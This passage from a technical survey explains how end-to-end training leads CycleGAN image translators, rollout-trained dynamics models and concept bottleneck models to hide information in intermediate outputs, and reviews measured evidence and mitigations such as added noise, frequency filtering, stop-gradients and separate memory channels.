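If three brightness levels of noise destroy the signal, developers could add noise to the map during training, before $G$ receives it. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) tried this in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, using about eight brightness levels of noise on the map data. In the worked example, a little noise makes the best signal stronger, and the signal stops being worthwhile only when the noise is strong enough.

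They also tested a *guess discriminator*, which receives a photograph and its reconstruction in random order and has to pick out the reconstruction.

Their main measure, *reconstruction honesty*, relies on the fact that a map or label image should contain only a few colours. They replaced each pixel of the generated map with the nearest permitted colour, reconstructed the photograph from this cleaned map, and recorded how much the error increased. If the slight deviations in colour carried nothing, the increase would be zero. (A code that works by choosing among the permitted colours would survive the cleaning, so a score of zero would not rule out every hidden signal.) The results for photographs and maps were:

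| Training | Increase in error after cleaning | Sensitivity to noise | Overlap with the true map | Cycle weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 21.8 | 251 | 0.175 | 10 and 10 |
| With noise | 12.3 | 222 | 0.187 | 10 and 10 |
| With guess discriminator | 7.5 | 235 | 0.184 | 1 and 2 |

Adding noise removed a little under half of the dependence on the hidden signal, and the maps became slightly more accurate. The guess discriminator appears to do better, but that version also used a much smaller weight on the cycle loss. Lowering that weight should reduce the hidden signal by itself, so the comparison doesn't show how much the discriminator contributed.

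Hidden signals can also conceal mistakes. On scenes from a driving game, CycleGAN labelled a car partly as building and partly as tree, then reconstructed the car perfectly. The cycle loss was supposed to penalize such mistranslations. With noise, the increase in error after cleaning fell from 27.4 to 9.2 on these scenes, though the researchers had again lowered the cycle weights.

Bashkirova and colleagues also tested a one-to-one task, translating a video frame of one computer-generated actor into a frame of another in the same pose, with the same background and lighting, so there should be no missing information to hide. But the standard CycleGAN was about six times as sensitive to noise as the version trained with noise (6.5 against 1.1), and its translations were less accurate (a mean squared error of 32.5 against 22.2). Sensitivity to noise is only indirect evidence of a hidden signal.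 If there was one, a likely reason is that the networks had not learnt the correct translation, so a faint copy of the original still helped them translate the image back.

### Blurring, flipping and rotating

Other ways of disturbing the intermediate image have been less successful. In *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing*, Gao, Wei and colleagues (2021) studied networks that change one attribute of a face, such as adding glasses, and are trained with a cycle loss that requires the reverse edit to restore the original. One such network, StarGAN, lost the face's wrinkles and moles when it added glasses, but they returned when it removed the glasses.

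The hidden signal also interfered with later edits. When Gao and colleagues fed an edited face back into the network and requested a different change, the network tended to output the original face. It had learnt to rebuild the original from the hidden signal, largely regardless of the requested change.

One attempt to prevent hidden information applied Gaussian blur, flips and rotations to the edited image during training. The network still failed to draw the fine details and satisfied the cycle loss through hidden information, though no measurements were given. Plausibly, these changes failed because a network can learn to compensate for them. Flips and rotations only move pixels, so a second network can learn to decode the hidden information in its new position. Blur weakens fine detail without adding randomness, so a network can amplify what is left. Noise, by contrast, makes nearby signals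 impossible to tell apart.

Penalizing the network for changing a face when no edit was requested didn't solve the problem either. It suppressed the hidden signal, but the network also stopped making the requested edits.

### Filtering out fine detail

The signal Chu and colleagues found is mostly fine detail, so a filter can remove much of it. Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023) used one in *Focus on Content not Noise*. They wanted to train a network to find cell nuclei in microscope images, but labelling nuclei by hand is slow. To get labelled images, they drew artificial masks made of ellipses and had a CycleGAN turn each mask into a realistic microscope image.

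In a severe case, the generated image showed a single nucleus, but the second generator recovered the entire mask of many nuclei from it. Such an image is bad training data because its labels mark nuclei that don't appear in it.

Their filter uses the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. It sets the finest half to zero and converts the result back to pixels. Only the cycle loss uses the filtered image, while the discriminators still judge the unfiltered one. Utz and colleagues then trained the nucleus-finding network on the generated images, with the reconstructed masks as labels, and tested it on real images. The F1 score combines the share of reported nuclei that are real with the share of real nuclei found, and the overlap threshold sets how closely an outline must match. These are the scores on the more varied of their two data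 sets, averaged over three runs:

| CycleGAN training | F1 at overlap 0.5 | F1 at overlap 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.6 | 43.3 |
| Frequency filter | 74.0 | 67.4 |
| Denoising network | 74.7 | 62.4 |
| Added noise | 50.3 | 44.5 |

At the looser threshold, the filter raised precision from 74 to 94 per cent, while the share of real nuclei found fell from 64 to 61 per cent. This makes sense if the network had learned from the original labels to report nuclei that weren't there. The gains were smaller on the second, more uniform data set (from 92.1 to 94.1, and from 77.3 to 85.7).

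The denoising network, an earlier proposal, did about as well at the looser threshold but didn't remove all the hidden information. Adding noise seemed to remove it, but made training unstable, and the scores varied so much between runs that the averages mean little.

The filter made the mask reconstruction depend on visible content, so the reconstructed masks agreed better with the generated images and contained only the nuclei visible in them. The generated images still did not match the original ellipse masks. The filter also removes any legitimate fine detail and would not stop the network from encoding information in coarser patterns.

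### Giving the missing information its own route

Disturbing the signal does not change the cycle loss, which still depends on information that the map has no proper place for. Chu and colleagues proposed adding a fourth channel to the map's red, green and blue. This channel could hold details such as roof colours and tree positions, which would reduce the incentive to hide them in the visible channels. They left testing this for future work.

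Gao and colleagues took a related approach to face editing. They passed the input's fine detail directly to the last layers of the generator and added a discriminator that evaluates only fine detail. This suits face editing because wrinkles should be visible in the edited picture. The same solution would not work for street maps, which should not show roof dots.

*StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different problem. Aerial photographs contain no place names, so a generator trained to turn them into realistic maps invents names. In the opposite direction, a CycleGAN that starts from a real map can hide its names in the photograph it draws and restore them correctly when it turns the photograph back into a map. The hidden information is precisely the content that has no counterpart in the other kind of image, so StegoGAN uses it to identify that content.

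When StegoGAN translates a map into a photograph, an extra network scores each internal feature from 0 to 1 for how unmatchable it is. The first generator draws the photograph from the matchable part alone. Weak noise then disrupts any code in the photograph's pixels, and the unmatchable part goes straight to the second generator, which uses it to restore the names. When the second generator draws maps from photographs during training, it also receives unmatchable features from a real map, so its maps can pass the discriminator without invented names. After training, it uses the photograph alone.

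Wu and colleagues compared StegoGAN with other methods at turning French aerial photographs into maps, using maps with place names for training and maps without them for testing. StegoGAN drew 66 per cent of pixels to within two brightness levels of the true map, compared with 15 per cent for CycleGAN and 55 per cent for the best of the other methods. They also trained on brain scans in which only the target collection contained tumours, then tested on healthy brains. The rate of falsely drawn tumour pixels fell from 21.9 to 1.1 per 10,000. In a third test, highways appeared in up to 65 per cent of the training maps but in none of the photographs, and StegoGAN drew no false highways.

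These figures measure invented content, not how much hidden information is left in the pixels. The separation is also rough. In the version Wu and colleagues used, the scores flagged 81 per cent of the place-name area, but place names made up only about a quarter of everything flagged. Much of the rest was features such as rivers and highways, whose appearance varies considerably. The researchers accept that "unmatchable" is partly a matter of judgement.

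A separate route also needs a penalty on how much it carries. StegoGAN's penalty keeps the unmatchable part small. When Wu and colleagues removed it, the network could send everything by the separate route, and the maps became much less realistic. Their Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, rose from 77 to 271 (lower is better). The fourth channel that Chu and colleagues proposed might have the same problem if its use isn't penalized.

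### Cycle-consistent models in 2025 and 2026

Image translation has moved to newer kinds of generator but still uses the round trip. In *CycleDiff*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) combine it with diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise in many steps. They train the translation and the diffusion models together and apply a cycle loss at every step. Their tasks include maps and satellite images.

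*UniCycleFlow* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the two generators with one network that describes a gradual change from one kind of image to the other. The change turns photographs into maps when run forwards and maps into photographs when run backwards. The method uses stop-gradients, but explicitly not in the cycle loss, so the error in the reconstructed photograph still adjusts how the network draws the map. Adding the cycle loss to an otherwise similar version improved the average FID over ten tasks from 62.0 to 55.9.

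Zhou and colleagues mention hidden information as a known weakness of earlier cycle-consistent models. They evaluate their own model with FID and a similar score, which both compare whole collections of images, so maps could score well on both and still contain photographs. Training still rewards hiding information. How much the new generators do this is still unknown, but Chu and colleagues' noise test could help answer that.

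Developers can also drop the round trip, which removes the later loss that rewarded hiding the photograph. DCLGAN, a 2021 method, compares patches of the input with patches of the output instead. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, its average FID, a measure of image quality, was 62.6, far better than the original CycleGAN's 137.6 and not far behind UniCycleFlow's 55.1.

The original CycleGAN is also still in use. *Virtual Chromoendscopy with Tunable Visibility Enhancement* (2026) applies it to endoscope images to imitate the effect of spraying dye on the tissue. A doctor would look only at the translated image, so a faint signal in it would do no harm by itself. But a low cycle loss would not be evidence that the visible image had kept every lesion, because the network could restore a lesion from a signal the doctor cannot see.

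## Learned dynamics models trained through their own predictions

A learned dynamics model predicts the next state of a physical or simulated system from its current state. Weather forecasting, fluid simulation and robot control need predictions many steps ahead, so the model takes each predicted state as the input for its next prediction. The resulting sequence is called a *rollout*, and every predicted state in it except the last is an intermediate state. Each intermediate state should match the real system at that moment, and the rest of the forecast depends on it.

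Training a dynamics model through its own rollouts rewards hiding information in the predicted states mainly when those states would otherwise lack something the next step needs. A physical state can contain everything the next step needs, whereas a street map has to leave out most of what is in a photograph.

### Why developers train on rollouts

In *one-step training*, the model $f_\theta$ receives a measured state $s_{k-1}$, and training minimises $\|f_\theta(s_{k-1}) - s_k\|^2$, the squared distance between the model's prediction and the next measured state. But in a rollout the model receives its own predictions, which are slightly wrong, and the errors compound. If every step adds an error of 0.01 and increases the existing error by 20 per cent, the total after 20 steps is about 1.9.

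The predictions can also leave the range of states the model was trained on. In *Active Exploration for Robotic Manipulation*, Schneider, Belousov and colleagues (2022) trained a robot arm to push a ball up a tilted table, using a learned model to plan 20 steps ahead. The predicted states often exploded at the end of a rollout. The researchers explain that one bad prediction can land in a region the system never visits, where the model has no data, so the next prediction is probably bad too.

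Developers often train dynamics models on rollouts, in which the model takes its own predictions as input, so that it learns to handle errors in those predictions. *Regularization of ML models for Earth systems by using longer model timesteps* (2025) lists GraphCast, FourCastNet, Stormer, FuXi and Aurora among the weather models trained this way. GenCast, another weather model, is stable without rollout training.

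### One loss, two gradients

Start from a measured state, $\hat s_0 = s_0$, and let $\hat s_k = f_\theta(\hat s_{k-1})$. The *multi-step loss* compares every predicted state with the measured one:

$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k\,\ell_k, \qquad \ell_k = \|\hat s_k - s_k\|^2,$$

where the weights $\alpha_k$ set how much each step counts. Each $\ell_k$ is the local loss for $\hat s_k$ and also a later loss for all the predictions before it.

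Backpropagation through the whole rollout gives

$$\frac{d\ell_k}{d\theta} = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{\partial \ell_k}{\partial \hat s_k}\,J_k J_{k-1}\cdots J_{j+1}\,\frac{\partial f_\theta(\hat s_{j-1})}{\partial\theta}, \qquad J_i = \frac{\partial \hat s_i}{\partial \hat s_{i-1}}.$$

$J_i$ is the *Jacobian* of step $i$, the matrix describing how the step's output responds to small changes in its input. The last factor is the direct effect of the parameters on step $j$, with the input to that step held fixed. When $j = k$, the product contains no Jacobians.

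A stop-gradient on each state before it goes back into the model (*detaching* it) removes every term with a Jacobian:

$$\left.\frac{d\ell_k}{d\theta}\right|_{\text{detached}} = \frac{\partial \ell_k}{\partial \hat s_k}\,\frac{\partial f_\theta(\hat s_{k-1})}{\partial\theta}.$$

The predictions are the same whether or not the gradient is detached. The detached gradient trains each step to predict better from the input it received. The terms it drops would adjust an early prediction to help later ones. In a 12-step rollout, the full gradient has 78 terms and the detached gradient has 12.

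Many of the dropped terms help make the model's predictions accurate. If an error in one part of the first prediction grows tenfold by the fifth step, these terms train the model to be especially accurate in that part. But they also reward a small inaccuracy that a later step can use.

### A ball whose velocity appears only once

Suppose a ball starts at an integer position $x_0$ and moves by $v = +1$ or $v = -1$ at every step. The model receives $x_0$ and $v$ at the start, but afterwards only its own predicted position. Starting positions vary so widely that a position alone gives no information about the direction.

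An accurate first prediction is $x_0 + v$. The second step then receives the ball's position without its direction. The ball is equally likely to go either way, so the best guess is that it stays where it is, and the squared error is 1.

Now let the first prediction be $x_0 + v + 0.01v$. For a ball at 5 moving right, this is 6.01 instead of 6. The second step can round this to 6, get the direction from the sign of the remainder, and predict 7 exactly. The signal adds 0.0001 to the squared error of the first step and removes the error of 1 from the second.

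The benefit increases with longer rollouts. Over five steps, a model that loses the direction after its first prediction has errors of 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16, which total 30. Repeating the signal in the first four predictions adds 0.0004 in error but removes the entire 30.

To see how training finds the signal, let its strength be $\varepsilon$ and suppose that the second step multiplies the remainder by $w$. Then

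$$L = \varepsilon^2 + (1 - w\varepsilon)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial\varepsilon} = 2\varepsilon - 2w(1 - w\varepsilon).$$

The part containing $w$ comes from the second step's loss, and $w$ is that step's Jacobian. This is the earlier Gaussian example without noise, so an even weaker signal would work just as well. In practice, numerical precision and the network's ability to respond sharply to its input limit how weak the signal can be. For example, a signal of $0.01v$ needs a Jacobian of 100.

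Several changes to the feedback would prevent this particular signal:

| What the second step receives | Error at step one | Error at step two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate position | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Position plus $0.01v$ | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Detached position, after training | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rounded position | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Position and a separate memory of $v$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A stop-gradient leaves only $2\varepsilon$ in the derivative, so the signal decays. The second step still lacks the direction, so its error stays at 1. Some incentives remain even when the state is detached, partly because both steps share their parameters.

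Rounding the position to an integer erases $0.01v$ before the second step can use it, but a coarser code could survive. When necessary, the first step could push its prediction just past the halfway point in the direction of motion, so that it rounds to an even number if $v = +1$ and an odd number if $v = -1$. This is necessary half the time and adds an error of 0.25 each time, or 0.125 on average. The second step can then recover the direction but not whether the position has shifted, which leaves an error of 0.25. The total error of 0.375 is still well below 1.

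Ordinary backpropagation wouldn't find this code, because the derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere. A method that needs only rewards, such as the policy gradient, might find it. But the rounded position would be off by a whole unit half the time, so anyone who compared it with the measured position would notice.

A separate memory variable solves the problem without a loss of accuracy. It gives the second step the direction, so any deviation in the predicted position only adds to the loss. Passing back the last two positions would also work, since their difference is $v$, and both numbers would keep their ordinary meaning. An unlabelled memory could come to hold other information too, as could the extra image channel that Chu and colleagues proposed for CycleGAN, but people would at least know to look for it there.

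### When a rollout rewards a hidden signal

The ball's velocity matters because an accurate position at step one doesn't contain everything useful for step two. Let $c$ be everything the model received at the start. The useful information that would be missing from an accurate first prediction is

$$I(s_2; c \mid s_1).$$

For the ball, this is 1 bit. It is zero if the state is complete, because once the present state is known, the past doesn't help predict the future. In that case, a model that predicts each step perfectly minimises every term of the multi-step loss at once, and a hidden signal would only add to the error.

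Training through rollouts can encourage hidden information when the predicted state leaves out something that affects the future, an early step has information about it, and later steps have no proper memory for it. The robot in Schneider and colleagues' study is a realistic example. Its state included the ball's position and velocity but not its spin, which partly determines whether the ball stays on the robot's finger. The model never received the spin itself, but each step received the robot's current action, which affects the spin. The next step didn't receive that earlier action, so a trace of it in the predicted state could improve the next prediction.

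As in the Gaussian example, a stricter local loss does not remove this incentive by itself. If the ball's first step is weighted 1,000 times as heavily, the signal adds 0.1 to the loss at that step but still reduces the later loss by 1. A stricter loss is effective when the state is also complete, because the signal then no longer reduces the later loss.

A complete state without scoring on the early steps has a different problem: nothing keeps the intermediate state tied to its meaning. A simple system in Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics*, shows this. The true state is multiplied by a constant $\theta_{\text{true}}$ at each step, and the model has to learn the constant from two noisy observations, $o_1$ and $o_2$:

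$$L_\alpha = \alpha(\theta s_0 - o_1)^2 + (1-\alpha)(\theta^2 s_0 - o_2)^2.$$

With $\alpha = 0$, only the second step counts, and $\theta$ and $-\theta$ fit equally well. If the true constant is 0.78, a model that learns −0.78 gets the sign of the first state wrong and then predicts the second perfectly. Benechehab and colleagues therefore have to assume that the correct sign is known. Anyone who treated the first predicted state as an estimate of the real one would be badly misled, even though it hides no information.

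Learned models are also imperfect, even when the state is complete and every step is scored. For example, a model that consistently underestimates movement at the second step might lower the total loss by overshooting slightly at the first. The full gradient can then make an early prediction less accurate without adding hidden information to it.

### What the long-range terms add

The most direct comparison of the two gradients is in *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics* (2024). List, Chen and colleagues compared one-step training, rollouts with detached states and rollouts with full gradients on chaotic waves, flow around a cylinder and turbulent flow. In *correction* tasks, a network improved an approximate step computed by a conventional solver. In *prediction* tasks, the network computed the whole step. They typically trained 8 to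 20 models for each set-up, differing only in their random starting parameters, and more than 400 for the correction tasks.

In the correction tasks, detached rollouts reduced the average error by 33 per cent compared with one-step training, and List and colleagues attribute another 15 per cent to the long-range gradients. They also report a total gain of 92 per cent from full gradients. The two sets of figures are consistent if the error fell by 48 per cent in all, since the one-step error would then be 92 per cent higher than the final one. In the prediction tasks, detached rollouts improved results by 41 per cent, and full gradients improved on that by a further 30 per cent. For small prediction networks, however, detached rollouts worked best.

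Much of the benefit therefore comes from training on predicted states, which doesn't require a gradient through them. Full gradients matter more in long rollouts. In the wave system, errors with detached states rose steeply when training rollouts exceeded 6 steps, while full gradients worked up to about 18 steps. List and colleagues explain that the detached gradient omits more of the true gradient as the rollout gets longer. Full gradients are also limited, because the products of Jacobians eventually explode in a chaotic system.

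Hidden information probably doesn't explain the advantage of full gradients in the wave system. At every step, the network receives the whole wave, sampled at 48 points, and the size of the domain. The loss also covers every step. Because the state is complete, the first prediction has no useful hidden information to pass to the second.

The flow simulations are less clear-cut. Their grids are four times coarser than the reference simulation's, so the states the network receives leave out small eddies. Two successive coarse states can contain clues about those eddies that a single state does not, so the predicted states could carry some extra information. List and colleagues measured how closely and for how long the forecasts followed the reference, but not whether the predicted states carried such information.

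### Methods that block the long-range terms

An earlier and influential method detaches the first prediction. Brandstetter, Worrall and Welling (2022), in *Message Passing Neural PDE Solvers*, trained networks to solve the equations that govern fluids and similar systems. Their *pushforward trick* runs the model for two steps but backpropagates only through the second. Together with the usual one-step loss, this amounts to

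$$L = \|f_\theta(s_0) - s_1\|^2 + \|f_\theta(\operatorname{sg}[f_\theta(s_0)]) - s_2\|^2,$$

where $\operatorname{sg}$ is the stop-gradient. The first prediction acts as a slightly wrong input from which the second step learns to recover.

Brandstetter and colleagues found that blocking the gradient through the first step was important, because it made training faster and seemingly more stable. They weren't sure why, but guessed that the errors have to stay large enough to be useful for training, and that training the first step to make them easier to correct would defeat the purpose. They did not test for a hidden signal, but their concern is similar to the one about hidden information, since in both cases the later loss adapts the first prediction to suit the second step.

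List and colleagues tried a similar method, in which the first step of the rollout has no loss and no gradient. It did slightly better than full gradients when training began with six-step rollouts, but full gradients did best when training began with single steps before moving to six. Blocking gradients may therefore help partly by avoiding trouble early in training.

Schneider and colleagues give the clearest reason for blocking these gradients. Their loss covers predictions up to 20 steps ahead, with half the weight on the first step, and the gradient for each prediction passes through the transition model only once. They wanted later steps to correct errors made earlier "and not vice versa". In the ball example, that rule would prevent the first position from shifting to help the second. They present the rule as a design choice, so their results don't show how much it contributed.

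The robotics study cites an earlier planner, PlaNet, which uses a stop-gradient in a different place. PlaNet works with compressed states that a network infers from camera images. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) describes a variant of its training in which states predicted several steps ahead have to match states inferred with the help of newer images. The stop-gradient is applied to the inferred states, which serve as targets, so that they don't move towards the predictions. In the robotics study, it is applied to the earlier predictions instead.

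Some systems block the gradient because their states are discrete. Minartz, Poels and Menkovski (2022), in *Towards Learned Simulators for Cell Migration*, trained a network to imitate a simulation of a living cell moving across a grid. Each grid square belongs to the cell, an obstacle or the background, so the gradient goes back only one step. They compared one-step training with a pushforward rollout, which scores only the last step, and a multi-step rollout, which scores every step.

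In one experiment, the cell moved among scattered walls, and a score measured how well the model reconstructed whole trajectories. In another, the cell passed a series of pillars, going left or right of each with equal probability. These results are for models that kept the cell's volume constant:

| Training | Trajectory score (higher is better) | Ended left | Ended in centre | Ended right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
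| One-step | −100,244 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| Pushforward | −12,976 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Multi-step | −4,689 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Original simulation | | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

The multi-step method came close to the original simulation even though no later loss could adjust an earlier state. Both rollout methods cut the gradient at the predicted state, so they differ mainly in their scoring of the early steps. In this case, scoring every step improved accuracy and helped keep the states tied to the simulation.

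### Why some developers keep the full gradient

Benechehab and colleagues think methods that treat predicted states as fixed training inputs are closer to data augmentation than to a proper optimisation of multi-step errors. Their method, for models used in reinforcement learning, backpropagates through the whole rollout and adjusts the weight of each future step. Two earlier studies that weighted all steps equally had found gains only for rollouts of two to five steps, and Benechehab and colleagues suggest that the equal weights were the reason. But a third study used equal weights successfully over ten steps.

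Their two-step example shows why a later loss can help when observations are noisy. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the estimate of $\theta$ from the first step alone has variance $\sigma^2/s_0^2$. The estimate from the second step alone has a variance of roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{4\theta_{\text{true}}^2 s_0^2},$$

which is smaller if $\theta_{\text{true}}$ is above one half. At 0.78, it is about 41 per cent of the first. The second step alone can give a biased estimate, but in their simulations an equal mix of the two reduced the variance without noticeable bias.

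Across a range of control tasks, models trained with the weighted multi-step loss predicted future states better than one-step models. For training controllers from recorded data, one-step models were already strong in systems without noise, and the multi-step loss was more promising in systems with noise. This benefit doesn't require a hidden signal, because later observations provide more evidence about the same dynamics.

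### Keeping information on purpose

When later steps need information that the visible state lacks, developers can give the model a separate place to store it. PlaNet splits its state into a random part and a deterministic memory that passes from step to step. In one of its tasks, a cart can move out of the camera's view, so the model has to store where the cart was. Hafner and colleagues found both parts were important on all six of their tasks.

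*Learning to Walk from Three Minutes of Real-World Data* (Levy, Westenbroek and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) gives a four-legged robot's model a separate code computed from the last five states. The robot's sensors do not measure the ground directly, but its recent movements contain clues about it. Training the model end to end on four-step rollouts is meant to force information about the ground into this code. After three minutes of data, the robot walked at 0.98 metres per second on hard ground and 0.53 on memory foam.

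The same pressure that would create a hidden signal here directs the information to a declared place. The safeguard is incomplete because the model also adds its predicted states to the history from which it computes the code, so a predicted joint angle could still carry extra information for a later step.

In *Dynamics-Informed Action Learning for Goal-Conditioned Latent Planning*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) go further and train the predicted states themselves to keep information about actions. Their planner, DIAL, represents each camera image as 192 numbers and searches for actions that lead to a goal image. A small network $G$ learns to work out, from two states observed at different times, which action began the change between them. Training then applies $G$ to predicted states:

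$$L_{\text{roll}} = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|G(\operatorname{sg}[z_t],\tilde z_{t+k}) - a_t\|^2.$$

Here $z_t$ is the observed starting state, $\tilde z_{t+k}$ is the state predicted $k$ steps later, and $a_t$ is the first action. The gradient passes through the rollout and changes the predictions, but this loss does not change $G$.

$G$ learns only from observed states and is held fixed for predicted ones, so a predicted state has to express the action in a form that $G$ can already recognise from real observations. In the ball example, the second step instead adapts to whatever signal the first step begins to send. Fixing $G$ makes a private code between it and the dynamics model less likely, although the network that turns images into states still learns alongside $G$ and can make actions easier to recover.

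In an ablation, adding this loss raised the average success rate on four simulated tasks from 86.5 to 89.5 per cent. Most of the gain came from one task, in which success rose from 82 to 92 per cent, while it didn't change on two others. On a block-pushing task with distant goals, lengthening the training rollouts from 5 to 10 steps reduced success from 58 to 34 per cent.

DIAL's states have no ordinary meaning for a person, so the action information isn't hidden in the same way as the ball's direction. But the experiment shows that a later loss can make predicted states carry chosen information, and that this information can help a planner.

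### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have found a hidden signal in a predicted physical state, but a literature search found no direct test for one in the rollouts of simulators or weather models. The search covered video models less thoroughly. Mathematically, training can reward such signals under the conditions above, and CycleGAN learned to produce them in images.

The closest evidence is about accuracy. *Small Models, Strong Priors*, a 2026 comparison of ways to fine-tune learned physics solvers, found that full backpropagation through rollouts gave competitive long forecasts but made single-step predictions less accurate. Another method also used full gradients but sometimes replaced a predicted input with the measured state. Its long forecasts improved about as much, and its single-step accuracy held up better.

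This fits the idea that later losses can distort early predictions. It also fits a hidden signal, which would be lost whenever a measured state replaced the predicted one. But the ball's signal barely reduces accuracy, so a clear drop in single-step accuracy is more likely to have another cause. For the same reason, good single-step accuracy would not rule out a signal.

Current weather models use both kinds of training. *Learning to Advect* (2026) describes a model trained first on six-hour predictions, then on rollouts of up to 12 steps (72 hours) with full backpropagation. The second phase uses a lower learning rate to preserve single-step accuracy. *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud* (2026) instead fine-tunes a model using its own outputs as inputs, and reports forecasts of up to seven days without the severe divergence of standard models.

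Rollout training is known to blur the forecasts of weather models. *Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model* (2025) attributes the blur to a double penalty, in which a sharp storm in the wrong place counts as an error both where the model put it and where it should have been, so a smoother forecast has a lower loss. Forecasters can see the blur, and it removes information from the predicted state rather than hiding more in it. A faint signal could in principle carry some of the lost detail to later steps, but this is conjecture.

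## Concept predictions that carry more than the concept

Researchers have many direct tests for hidden information in *concept bottleneck models* but none in rollouts. Each of these models, including the bird classifier from the first section, consists of two networks. The *concept predictor* takes an image and outputs a value for each concept on a fixed list, such as "black wings" or "hooked beak". The *label predictor* takes only those values and outputs the species.

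*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older design for modern neural networks so that people could read and correct the concepts. If a radiologist sees that a model has mistaken an image artefact for a bone spur, she can change that value and get a new diagnosis. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections on knee x-rays, where the model predicts ten clinical concepts and then grades arthritis from 0 to 3. Correcting two concepts cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

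Such corrections make sense only if each value represents the concept it is named after. *Leakage* is the term for information that a predicted concept carries beyond the concept itself.

### Three ways to train the two networks

In *independent* training, the concept predictor learns from images with annotated concepts, and the label predictor learns from the true concepts. *Sequential* training uses the same concept predictor, but the label predictor learns from its predictions. *Joint* training is end-to-end training and minimises

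$$L = L_{\text{label}}\big(f_\phi(g_\theta(x)),\,y\big) + \lambda\,L_{\text{concept}}\big(g_\theta(x),\,c\big),$$

where $g_\theta$ is the concept predictor, $f_\phi$ the label predictor, $c$ the true concepts and $y$ the true label. As in the worked example, $\lambda$ multiplies the local loss. Koh and colleagues compared all three on the knee x-rays and on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts:

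| Training | Label predictor learns from | Label loss changes the concepts | Wrong species | X-ray grading error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concepts | No | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | Predicted concepts | No | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | Predicted concepts | Yes | 19.9% | 0.418 |

The jointly trained model identified more birds correctly, and its concept predictions were no less accurate (3.1 per cent were wrong, against 3.4 per cent for the models trained in other ways). These figures can't show whether the predicted concept values also held extra information.

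Joint training with a stop-gradient at the concepts is equivalent to sequential training, because the concept predictor learns only from the annotations, except that the two networks learn at the same time instead of one after the other. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) implements sequential training this way for agents in a simulated kitchen. These agents earned about as much reward as agents trained jointly without the stop-gradient.

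### What 0.91 and 0.97 can mean

A *hard* concept value is yes or no, while a *soft* value is a probability or a score that can be converted to a probability. A person would read both 0.91 and 0.97 as saying that the bird has black wings, and rounding turns both into "yes". But the label predictor receives two different numbers and can map them to different species. For birds, Koh and colleagues gave the label predictor the scores before they were converted to probabilities, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which are 2.3 and 3.5 in this example.

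Suppose a jointly trained model must separate two equally common species that both have black wings and don't differ in any other concept. Lowering the predicted probability of black wings from 0.97 to 0.91 for one species raises its concept loss, $-\ln p$, by 0.064. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the weight Koh and colleagues used for birds, this adds about 0.0006 to the total loss. If the label predictor can then identify the species with certainty instead of guessing, the label loss falls by $\ln 2$, or 0.69. An output that gives both species the same value is therefore unstable, as in the worked example.

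### Predicted concepts that beat the true ones

If a predicted concept contains nothing but the concept, it shouldn't be more useful than the true value. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested this on the knee x-rays by training models with only one of the ten concepts. For comparison, they gave a label predictor the true value of the same concept. These are the grading errors, with the results for one concept averaged over all ten:

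| Input to the label predictor | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions, joint training | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Predictions, sequential training | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Predictions, independent training | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| True values | 0.69 | 0.16 |

With joint training, a single predicted concept was almost as useful for predicting the grade as all ten, and far more useful than that concept's true value. The concept predictor had evidently encoded information about the grade in a number that was supposed to describe a feature such as a bone spur.

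*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible with the true concepts.

Margeloiu and colleagues noted that the sequential and independent models had no incentive to encode the grade, and that both performed much like the true concept. However, the sequential models had lower error than the true concept in nine of the ten cases and tied in the other. The average difference was only about 0.05, but it suggests that some information leaked even without an incentive to encode it.

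### Leakage without joint training

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated this with concepts that should have been useless. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained a concept predictor on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the correct answer was always no. They then froze the concept predictor and trained a label predictor to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two predicted probabilities.

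The true concepts would give 50 per cent accuracy, the same as guessing, but the label predictor reached 69 per cent. The concept predictor's outputs still varied slightly from image to image, and this variation correlated with each image's position along the main direction in which the images differ (correlations of −0.72 and −0.67). A classifier given only that position could tell odd from even 86 per cent of the time.

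The concept loss does little to remove such variation. If the true answer is no, an output of 0.001 has a loss of about 0.001, and an output of 0.0001 has a loss of about 0.0001. Both losses are negligible, but the label predictor can learn to tell the outputs apart.

*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) gives a simpler example. Its data form four clusters at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is yes for the upper two clusters, and the label alternates from bottom to top (0, 1, 0, 1), so knowing the concept doesn't help predict the label. If the concept predictor's score is the height, its probabilities are about 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88. These are sensible values for the concept, but they also reveal the cluster and therefore the label. In the experiment, soft values gave 86 per cent accuracy and hard values 50 per cent.

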